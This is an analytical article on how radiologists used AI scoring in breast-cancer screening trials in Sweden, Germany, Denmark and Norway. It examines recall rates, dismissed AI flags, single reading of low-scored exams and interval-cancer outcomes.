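| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 | 38.6% (34.9–42.5) | 61 | 25% (20–31) |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 | 57.2% (53.3–61.0) | 9 | 2.5% (1.3–4.7) |
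| AI and two radiologists | 484 | 400 | 82.6% (79.0–85.8) | 137 | 34% (30–39) |

(The rows add up to 1,353 recalls, five more than the published total.)

The radiologists gave AI's flags some weight. They recalled 14% of women when only one radiologist had flagged the exam, 39% when AI had flagged it too, and 57% when a second radiologist had flagged it instead of AI. Some of both increases must come from the images, since an exam that two readers flag independently usually looks more suspicious than one that only one reader flags.

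### A thousand flags of each kind

Suppose that AI alone flags 1,000 exams and that one radiologist alone flags another 1,000. At the trial's rates, the consensus discussions would lead to these results:

AI alone: 1,000 × 0.0456 ≈ 46 women recalled, of whom 46 × 0.221 ≈ 10 have cancer.

One radiologist: 1,000 × 0.1416 ≈ 142 women recalled, of whom 142 × 0.034 ≈ 5 have cancer.

AI flags led to a third as many recalls as a single radiologist's flags, but twice as many cancers were found. The hospital recalled between four and five women for each cancer it found after an AI flag, and 29 for each cancer it found after a single radiologist's flag.

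The difference in recall is much too large to be due to chance. The difference in cancers per thousand flags is less certain because it is based on 19 cancers in one group and 9 in the other. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.6, so AI flags may have led to the detection of no more cancers per thousand than a colleague's flags.

Both radiologists had judged the exams of those 19 women normal. Dembrower and colleagues report in the main 2023 paper that the AI outline matched the site of the cancer in all 19 cases, so the AI had not flagged these exams by chance. Subtracting the cancers found by two radiologists from those found by all three readers shows that 11 of the 19 were invasive. Five of these were larger than 2 cm or had spread to a lymph node. Most of the others were presumably in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.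 Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives the positive predictive value for invasive cancers alone as 13% after an AI flag and about 3% after a single radiologist's flag.

### Recalls without an AI flag

The figure of 2.5% for two radiologists is easy to misread. It can look as though two radiologists who agree are nearly always wrong, but that row leaves out every exam that AI flagged too. Two radiologists agreed on

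629 + 484 = 1,113 exams,

and 146 of these women turned out to have cancer. AI had also flagged 137 of the 146. What remains in the row for two radiologists is mostly false alarms.

This row and the one for a single radiologist may be better evidence of under-reliance than the AI flags are, because the hospital knows the outcome for every woman it recalled. Across the two rows, 18 of 623 recalls found cancer, a positive predictive value of 2.9%. The radiologists could see that AI had not flagged these exams and recalled the women anyway. If they had always sided with AI, they would have spared 605 healthy women a recall but missed 18 cancers.

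Many radiologists would reject that trade-off, because the 18 cancers are almost 8% of those in the analysis. The trial's radiologists could still have given the AI scores more weight, such as by dismissing the least suspicious of these exams. The published counts do not show how many recalls that would have avoided or how many cancers it would have missed.

### The dispute over under-reliance

Dembrower and colleagues write that their results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support", depending on whether a flag came from AI or a colleague. They think this may have made AI appear less useful than it could be. Others put it more strongly. Lunit's *Despite strong performance from AI, fewer recalls from AI-flagged cases* (2025) describes a "trust gap" between clinicians and AI. Lunit makes the program and helped fund the trial, so it benefits if people blame radiologists for missed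 opportunities. Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, takes the threefold difference in recall to mean that radiologists are up to three times more likely to trust humans. Grimm's editorial accompanying the analysis (2025) is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

In the main paper, Dembrower and colleagues had treated the same decisions as a success. One radiologist plus AI flagged 21% more exams than two radiologists did, but would have recalled 4% fewer women. They credited the consensus discussion, in which radiologists dismissed AI's false alarms. The two papers are compatible, since the radiologists could have correctly dismissed hundreds of false alarms and also dismissed some cancers. Whether the dismissals were a success depends on how many cancers were among them.

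The 22% positive predictive value cannot answer that. The radiologists recalled the 86 women whose exams worried them most and dismissed the other 1,800 AI flags. If cancer had been as common among the dismissed flags, they would have hidden

1,800 × 0.221 ≈ 398 cancers,

more than all the cancers that the trial found. The protocol assumes that screening misses about 30% of cancers. With 269 found, that would mean roughly 115 missed among all the women in the trial, including those whose exams nobody flagged. Some cancers stay hidden until the next screening round, so 115 is no strict ceiling, but 398 is implausible.

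The table does not show how many of the dismissed AI flags were cancers, and even a rate of a few percent would matter. If the rate was 3.4%, the radiologists missed about 62 cancers and sent home women who were as likely to have cancer as those they recalled after only one radiologist had flagged them. If it was one in 1,000, they missed about two and were right to be strict.

If the radiologists had recalled women flagged only by AI at the same 14.2% rate, they would have recalled about 267 instead of 86. If 3.4% of the additional 181 women had cancer, the hospital would have found about six more cancers. The yield might have been higher, since these would have been the most suspicious of the dismissed exams, or close to zero if the radiologists had already recalled the women with cancer.

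### The missing follow-up

The researchers planned to settle this by following the women for 23 months. Capio S:t Göran Hospital also planned to test whether the consensus discussion missed more cancers when only AI had flagged the exam than when only a radiologist had. The last woman attended in June 2022, so follow-up ended in May 2024. AuntMinnie's report on the 2025 analysis still described the interval cancer study as future work, and the study's results do not seem to have appeared since. Grimm is more cautious there than in his title, writing that longer follow-up will give a more complete picture.

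Ideally, the follow-up would compare the 1,800 dismissed flags from AI with the 1,595 from single radiologists. It would also have to check where each later cancer appeared, because a tumour in the left breast does not show that the radiologists were wrong to dismiss a mark on the right.

Other studies show that AI sometimes marks a cancer before radiologists see it. An abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* describes 400 women with cancers detected at screening. Researchers ran AI on the women's exams from about a year earlier, which radiologists had read as negative, and it marked the spot where the cancer was later found in 158 of them. Because all 400 women had cancer, the result does not show how often AI marks a similar spot in a healthy woman, which a radiologist needs to know when deciding whether to dismiss a flag.

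### Other reasons to dismiss an AI flag

In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues offered an explanation for the lower recall rate after AI flags that doesn't depend on distrust of AI. Radiologists discussing an exam that only AI had flagged knew that two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious, which nudged them towards deciding against recall. When one radiologist had flagged an exam, only one colleague had judged it normal. Two experienced readers' judgments are evidence, so recalling fewer women after an AI flag would be reasonable even if AI and a radiologist were equally accurate.

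The AI-flagged exams may also contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, as the researchers acknowledge in remarks quoted by AuntMinnie. That would make it hard to act on a correct flag, because a radiologist who sees nothing has little reason to send a woman for further examination. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports that researchers suggest setting a score above which such women could be offered supplemental screening. That was not an option in Stockholm, where the discussion could only end in recall or a normal result.

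A colleague could have argued for a flag, which AI cannot do. In Stockholm this probably mattered less than one might think. The hospital chose the two radiologists by who was available, and if that amounted to chance, the one who had flagged an exam took part only

2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

of the time. Most human flags therefore had no advocate in the discussion either. They did come from somebody whom the two radiologists knew and whose judgment they had learned to assess over the years.

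AI's false alarms must have influenced the radiologists too. On average, each radiologist discussed about 340 exams that only AI had flagged, five or six a week, and three or four of those women turned out to have cancer. But radiologists acting alone raised at least as many false alarms per cancer found, so the number of false alarms cannot explain why AI flags were dismissed more often. The type of false alarm might explain it. An experienced colleague would seldom flag an ordinary blood vessel or an old scar, and if AI often did, the radiologists could dismiss those flags at a glance. The protocol included a planned review of dismissed AI flags to see whether earlier images or clinical information explained them, but the results do not seem to have been published.

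The radiologists were also new to AI when the trial began, and might have come to trust its flags more as they saw some confirmed. Dembrower and colleagues compared the trial's calendar quarters and found no significant differences in how the combinations of readers performed. This is weak evidence about trust, because the comparison did not track how often radiologists acted on AI flags, and 19 cancers over five quarters are too few to show a trend.

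The hospital had planned a better test, in which radiologists would fill in a short questionnaire after consensus discussions and researchers would study how far the radiologists took the AI result into account and whether this changed over time. Neither the questionnaire nor the study seems to have led to a publication. The protocol also ruled out checking the AI's accuracy during the trial, so that the results would not influence the radiologists' trust in it. The radiologists therefore had to form their opinion of the AI from the cases they discussed, without learning what happened to most of the women they did not recall.

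Giving the radiologists accuracy figures might not have changed much. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) describes experiments in which clinicians used AI to help diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans. At one stage they saw how well they and the AI had done before, but the researchers still conclude that under-reliance on the AI was common and persistent. However, the task was different, and the clinicians were not making decisions with colleagues.

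### What the same radiologists told interviewers

The seven radiologists whom Engström and Viberg Johansson interviewed at the hospital valued AI as confirmation rather than as a way to discover new things. Their decisions closely fit this description. They rarely recalled a woman whom only the AI had flagged, but did so much more often when a radiologist had flagged her too.

The interviews do not suggest that the radiologists disliked or distrusted the program. They were comfortable with its errors, and dismissing 95% of the AI-only flags may have felt like ordinary consensus work. Radiologists can think well of a tool and still give its warnings too little weight. "Trust gap" is therefore a doubtful name for a difference in recall, since nobody measured how the radiologists felt about each flag.

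If the radiologists expected an AI flag to confirm a human finding, they had less reason to search for a cancer that two colleagues had overlooked, and may have found fewer as a result. It is equally possible that they formed this expectation because they saw so few such cancers. The record cannot show which came first.

### A German study with the same design

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested the Stockholm arrangement in a German screening unit with six sites. Between August 2023 and February 2024, two radiologists read the exams of 15,356 women without seeing the AI result, and Transpara served as the third reader. Any exam that Transpara gave its top score of 10 went to consensus.

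The two radiologists and AI together sent 2,264 exams to consensus. One or both radiologists flagged 1,403 of these, so AI alone flagged the other 861. Similar subtractions give the numbers of recalls and cancers, and of exams that only radiologists flagged. To make the studies comparable, the Stockholm figures below combine exams flagged by one radiologist with those flagged by both.

| | Stockholm | German unit |
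|---|---|---|
| Women recalled after a flag from AI alone | 86 of 1,886 (4.6%) | 149 of 861 (17.3%) |
| Positive predictive value of these recalls | 22% | 6.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 such flags | 10 | 12 |
| Women recalled after flags from radiologists alone | 623 of 2,487 (25.1%) | 414 of 1,041 (39.8%) |
| Positive predictive value of these recalls | 2.9% | 3.1% |

In both Stockholm and Germany, radiologists were less likely to recall a woman when only AI had flagged her exam, and those they recalled were more likely to have cancer. But the difference was smaller in Germany, where radiologists recalled women flagged only by AI almost four times as often as in Stockholm.

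The German consensus conference makes the missing-advocate explanation less convincing. Both initial readers take part in it, and when only AI had flagged an exam, both had already judged it normal. No one was there to argue for the AI's finding, and two participants had a reason to defend their original reading, yet the conference still recalled 17% of these women.

The German radiologists were more willing to recall women but found only slightly more cancers per thousand AI flags. If the Stockholm radiologists had dismissed many cancers that further examination could have found, the German unit would probably have found clearly more. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the Stockholm radiologists missed fewer cancers than the phrase "trust gap" implies. The German result rests on only ten cancers, and the two studies used different programs and thresholds and screened women of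 different ages.

Lehnen and colleagues do not report whether their radiologists became more or less willing to act on AI flags during the six months. Radiologists in PRAIM faced a similar choice with safety-net alerts, except that the AI result conflicted with their own verdict.

The Stockholm hospital now has the data for a better test. Since June 2023, at most one radiologist, instead of two, has cleared a woman whom only AI flags. If radiologists now recall many more of these women, much of their earlier strictness was probably due to two colleagues having cleared them, although longer experience with AI could have the same effect. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported a comparison of screening before and after the change, but it covers the program's overall performance. Nobody seems to have published the recall rate for AI flags after the change.

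## What the records show about exams AI marks as likely normal

The Stockholm records cover exams that someone or the AI had flagged. Most exams the AI clears never reach a consensus discussion, so other data are needed to test whether the radiologists' unease about them is justified. Large studies are available from Germany, Denmark and southern Sweden. Radiologists seldom find cancer in these exams. In Germany they read them faster than other exams, but flagged them about as often with AI support as without it. It is harder to establish how many cancers radiologists miss, because nobody seems to have published interval cancers separately for exams with low AI scores.

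### The German comparison

PRAIM was an observational study, so nobody assigned women or radiologists to AI. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI-supported viewer, and to the control group if neither did. Because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each exam, at least 108 of the 119 read exams in both groups.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised cancer detection by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Recall hardly changed. Both estimates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, as a comparison with the raw counts shows:

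| | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |
| Positive predictive value, raw | 14.5% | 15.6% | −7% |
| Positive predictive value, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% |

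The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged normal and their old viewer for the rest. Take an invented pair of readers with 10,000 exams. The AI tags 6,000 of them as normal, and none of these contains a cancer. The other 4,000 contain 60, and the pair find all 60 whichever viewer they use. They read 90% of the tagged exams in the AI viewer, but only 30% of the others. The two groups then look like this:

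AI group: 5,400 + 1,200 = 6,600 exams with 18 cancers, or 2.7 per 1,000.

Control group: 600 + 2,800 = 3,400 exams with 42 cancers, or 12.4 per 1,000.

AI seems to have cut detection by more than three quarters, although it made no difference at all.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated for each exam the probability *p* that its readers would use the AI viewer, given who they were and whether the exam had a normal tag. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each exam in the AI group a weight of 1 − *p* and each exam in the control group a weight of *p*. In the example, *p* is 0.9 for tagged exams and 0.3 for the others, so the weighted numbers are

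tagged: 5,400 × 0.1 = 540 and 600 × 0.9 = 540,

not tagged: 1,200 × 0.7 = 840 and 2,800 × 0.3 = 840.

After weighting, both groups contain the same mix of exams and the same weighted number of cancers (12.6). The method gives most weight to exams that readers were about equally likely to read in either viewer. The 17.6% therefore mainly describes radiologists who switched between viewers, and applies less to those who used AI nearly always or hardly ever.

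The surplus of easy exams helps explain why the raw gain in detection was so small, but not why raw recall was higher in the AI group, since easy exams lead to fewer recalls. More likely, the radiologists who used the AI viewer most recall many women even without it.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI, which should show no effect. The difference in detection was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval leaves room for a bias of several percent. The weighting accounts for the tag and the readers, but not for what a radiologist saw after opening the exam. If a radiologist noticed something difficult and switched to the old viewer for its zoom function, that would have moved a likely cancer into the control group and made AI look worse than it was.

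### How radiologists treated the normal tag

The AI tagged 262,055 of the 461,818 exams as normal, or 56.7%. It also scored the control group's exams, which makes it possible to compare what radiologists did with tagged exams in each group. The percentages below are shares of the tagged exams.

| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
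| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Led to recall | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Led to biopsy | 82 (0.05%) | 86 (0.08%) |
| Cancer found | 20 (0.013%) | 25 (0.023%) |

Radiologists in the AI group still sent about one in 19 tagged exams to consensus, much the same share as in the control group. But in more than half of the AI group's exams, only one of the two readers had AI support, so the reader without it may have raised many of the flags.

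Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag could make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, which would be a useful form of automation bias. The raw counts support this only slightly. Recall was 13% more common in the AI group than in the control group among exams tagged normal, and 31% more common among exams without a tag. If the AI group's radiologists tended to recall more women in general, the tag may have slightly reduced that tendency, but recalls prompted by the safety net also explain part of the 31% difference.

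The last row of the table is less comfortable. Per tagged exam, radiologists in the AI group found only a little over half as many cancers as those in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found

154,891 × 25 ÷ 107,164 ≈ 36 cancers

instead of 20. The tag may have led them to overlook some. But the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, so chance could almost account for the difference. These counts are also unadjusted. A radiologist who saw the tag in the worklist and still thought an exam needed a closer look may have opened it in the old viewer, and the control group would then have received the more suspicious of the tagged exams.

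Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers in 155,000 exams, or one in 9,600. The comparison is still worth repeating once the researchers can add the cancers that appeared later.

### Reading time as a sign of reliance

The AI viewer recorded how long radiologists spent on each exam. The median was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal and 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert. The means were higher, 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for all others, because some exams took much longer than most. An exam has four images, so radiologists spent about four seconds or less per image on half of the tagged exams.

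Some of the difference in reading times probably reflects reliance on AI, meaning a change in what radiologists do because of its output. The viewer's tab for tagged exams is meant to speed up their reading, and a radiologist who opens it knows what to expect. But the AI tags the plainest exams, which radiologists would read quickly without any tag. The old viewers did not record reading times, so nobody can compare the same kind of exam with and without the tag.

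The trust that radiologists report is an opinion about the AI, and it need not match their behaviour. A radiologist with a long worklist may hurry through the tagged exams without thinking highly of the software, and one who considers it excellent may still study each image for as long as before. The German data on reading time and flags show how radiologists behaved as a group, but not what any of them thought of the AI. In Denmark, Møhl and other researchers recorded how radiologists felt about reading low-scored exams alone, but nobody timed the readings.

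The German times do show how little radiologists gain, in cancers found, from reading AI-cleared exams. If readers in the old viewer took as long as those in the AI viewer, the AI group's two readings of each tagged exam took

154,891 × 2 × 39 seconds ≈ 3,360 hours,

which is 168 hours of reading for each of the 20 cancers. For exams without a tag, the same calculation gives about 2.4 hours per cancer.

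Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged exams. Detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group, recall would have been 15% below it, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer readings. These figures would appeal to a program short of staff, but 20 women whose cancers radiologists found in tagged exams would have received a normal result. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that radiologists missed in those exams.

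### Accepting and rejecting the safety net

The safety net alerted radiologists when AI contradicted a normal verdict they had just given. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 exams, accepted it in 1,077 (48%) and rejected it in the other 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists reversed their own verdict after about half of the safety net's alerts, and more than a third of the women then recalled had cancer. They do not seem to have done so automatically, since the median reading time for exams in the safety net's range was 99 seconds, over three times as long as for exams with neither a tag nor an alert. The acceptance rate looks high compared with Stockholm, where radiologists readily dismissed AI flags, but the safety net was more selective. Its alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of exams, whereas AI alone had flagged more than 3% in Stockholm.

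The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain in detection of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably overstated, because an alert required only one reader to have judged the exam normal, and the other reader could have flagged some of the cancers.

Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer. The researchers plan to follow these women for two to three years and do not appear to have published any results. The safety net cannot catch a cancer in an exam that the AI has cleared. If the first reader also misses it, only a second reader can still catch it, and low-scored exams in Denmark do not get a second reader.

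### Low-scored exams in Denmark

*Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* (Lauritzen et al., 2024) compared women screened in the Danish capital region in roughly the year before AI was introduced with those screened in the first 11 months after. The cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. Vejborg, counting over a slightly longer period, found that the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

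A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because other things may have changed too. Women screened with AI had waited longer since their previous exam, which gave cancers more time to grow. Vejborg's breakdown suggests that the longer wait does not fully explain the rise in detection. Among women screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years after their last exam, detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96% with AI. It was also higher with AI among women with shorter and longer gaps, but those figures are too uncertain to prove much alone.

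It is less clear that AI caused the fall in recall. The region's recall rate was 2.5% between 2018 and 2020, when it had no AI. The year before AI was therefore unusual, and the return to the earlier level may have had little to do with AI.

The outcomes of the low-scored exams are more relevant to the radiologists' unease. By the end of 2022, a single radiologist had read each of 53,438 such exams. The radiologists recalled 215 women (0.40%), of whom 14 had cancer, or about one cancer for every 15 recalls. In Germany, radiologists found one cancer for every 95 recalls among the tagged exams in the AI group, and one for every 46 in the control group.

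Danish radiologists reading alone recalled far fewer women whose exams AI had marked as likely normal than German radiologists did. They found 2.6 cancers per 10,000 of these women, compared with 1.3 and 2.3 in the two German groups. The comparison does not establish that one Danish reader is as good as two German ones, because Danish radiologists recall fewer women in general and the programs used different software. The Danish low-risk group also included a larger share of all exams, some of which the German software might not have marked as likely normal. The numbers of cancers are also very small.

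If the same 19 radiologists did all the single readings, each read about 2,800 low-scored exams in 13 months and found, on average, less than one cancer. A radiologist who reads these exams alone usually gets no sign that her reading made a difference.

### Cancers that appear after a normal result

Detection and recall figures don't include cancers that both the radiologists and the AI miss, because those exams are recorded as normal. These cancers are found later, either between screenings, as interval cancers, or at the next screening round. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told The Straits Times that interval cancers serve as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take many years to count.

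Detecting more cancers at screening does not guarantee fewer interval cancers. In PRAIM, more than half of the adjusted gain in detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Some in situ cancers would have become dangerous before the next screening, but others would never have caused harm. PRAIM's published results cover at least 200 days after each exam, which is long enough to complete the diagnosis of recalled women but too short to count interval cancers over two years.

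MASAI's main result, published in January 2026, was an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). Lund University gives the counts as 82 and 93 cancers.

The ratio between the two rates is 0.88, which is where the widely reported 12% reduction comes from. Its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI "reduces the rate of breast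 cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, but it does make a large increase unlikely, even though about nine in ten exams had a single reader.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were large or had spread into the skin or chest wall (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and do not claim that they rule out chance.

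The trial's clearest difference was in sensitivity. With AI, screening caught 80.5% of all cancers detected at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with 73.8% without AI. Combined with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers evidently would not have caused symptoms within two years.

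The later Danish results show the same pattern more strongly. In a follow-up of 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI, Lauritzen and colleagues report that the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. The difference is just statistically significant, and it is unclear whether the analysis has been through peer review. The ratio is the number of interval cancers divided by the sum of interval cancers and cancers detected at screening. It can therefore fall simply because radiologists detect more at screening. Detection was 6.5 per 1,000 women before AI and 7.8 with it, which allows one to work back to the interval cancers themselves:

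before AI: 6.5 × 30.3 ÷ 69.7 ≈ 2.8 per 1,000 women,

with AI: 7.8 × 26.7 ÷ 73.3 ≈ 2.8 per 1,000 women.

If these figures all refer to the same women, the risk of an interval cancer did not change, and the ratio improved only because screening found more cancers. This is still a good result for single reading, since radiologists did 36% fewer readings without an increase in interval cancers. But the evidence that screening missed less disease is weaker than the ratio suggests.

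### What the averages hide

AI-supported screening changes how both high-scored and low-scored exams are read, and program-wide figures combine the two effects. In MASAI, radiologists had AI markings to help them find cancers, but most exams had one reader instead of two. If the markings prevented 20 interval cancers and the loss of second readers added nine, the total would fall by 11, as it did in the trial, but women with low-scored exams would be worse off than before.

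The trial's totals do at least set a limit to the risk. About 90% of the 53,043 women in the AI group, by the count in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, had a single reader. Even if all 82 interval cancers had occurred among these women, the rate would be

82 ÷ 47,700 ≈ 1.7 per 1,000.

The real figure is probably lower. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) analyzes past exams from the Norwegian program with the same version of Transpara that MASAI used. It reports that 45% of women with interval cancers had received the top score of 10 at their previous screening. In MASAI, exams with that score had two readers. If the other 55% of interval cancers also followed lower-scored exams in MASAI, about 45 of the trial's 82 followed a single reading, or slightly under one per 1,000 single-read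 exams. That share may have been higher in MASAI because its radiologists, unlike the Norwegian readers, had AI markings to help them detect cancers in high-scored exams.

At a rate of one per 1,000, a Danish radiologist who does about 2,500 single readings a year (the average up to the end of 2022) would mark exams as normal for two or three women a year who later develop an interval cancer. This is a rough estimate, because Danish women wait longer between exams than Swedish women and the Danish limit for single reading is stricter. But it suggests that interval cancers do follow some of the exams the Danish radiologists felt responsible for, perhaps a couple of times a year for each radiologist.

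A second reader would not necessarily have caught a cancer that appeared after a normal screening exam. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 82 of them (69%). The other 37 cancers were potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which covers 46 cancers, radiologists classed 41% of the screening exams as truly negative and 17% as clear misses, while the rest showed minimal signs. These radiologists had more information than most readers because tomosynthesis produces layered images.

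By the Swiss proportion, fewer than one of these two or three women would have had a cancer visible on her exam. A visible cancer is easier to see for someone who already knows the woman has one, so an ordinary second reader would have caught only some of them. A radiologist who learns of an interval cancer cannot easily tell whether missing it was a mistake. Nor does having no interval cancers prove that she read carefully, because a slow-growing cancer she missed may stay hidden until the next screening round.

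Newer software may not help much with cancers that are hard for both the AI and radiologists to see. In the Norwegian comparison, Transpara version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% with version 2.1, 45.0% with version 1.7). The Danish capital region now uses a 2.1 version, so single readers there may come across fewer cancers that the AI scored too low. That would make a low score seem more trustworthy, without a matching fall in the cancers that are hard for both to see.

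MASAI's single readers were also mostly experienced, as the researchers acknowledged in The Straits Times. The trial's average results therefore don't show how well the next generation of Danish radiologists will perform, because their training leaves out the lowest-scored exams.

### What the Norwegian trial could add

A fair test of single reading would compare low-scored exams read by one radiologist with equally low-scored exams read by two. The Norwegian trial, AIMS 1, allows this comparison. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, AI also analyzes the control group's exams, but the results stay unavailable until data collection is complete. Researchers can then identify the control group's low-scored exams, all of which two radiologists read without seeing the score. Single readers in the trial do not see the score either, so any difference would come from having one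 reader instead of two.

AIMS 1 has no published results yet. If recruitment finishes during 2026, as hoped, two years of follow-up for the last women recruited would run to the end of 2028.

Even a trial this large may not settle the matter. If 70% of the planned 140,000 exams have low scores, each half of the trial will include about 49,000 of them. At one interval cancer per 1,000 exams, each group would have about 49, and the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups would run from about 0.67 to 1.49. The researchers could then rule out a doubling of interval cancers among women whose exams had a single reader, but not a 40% increase.
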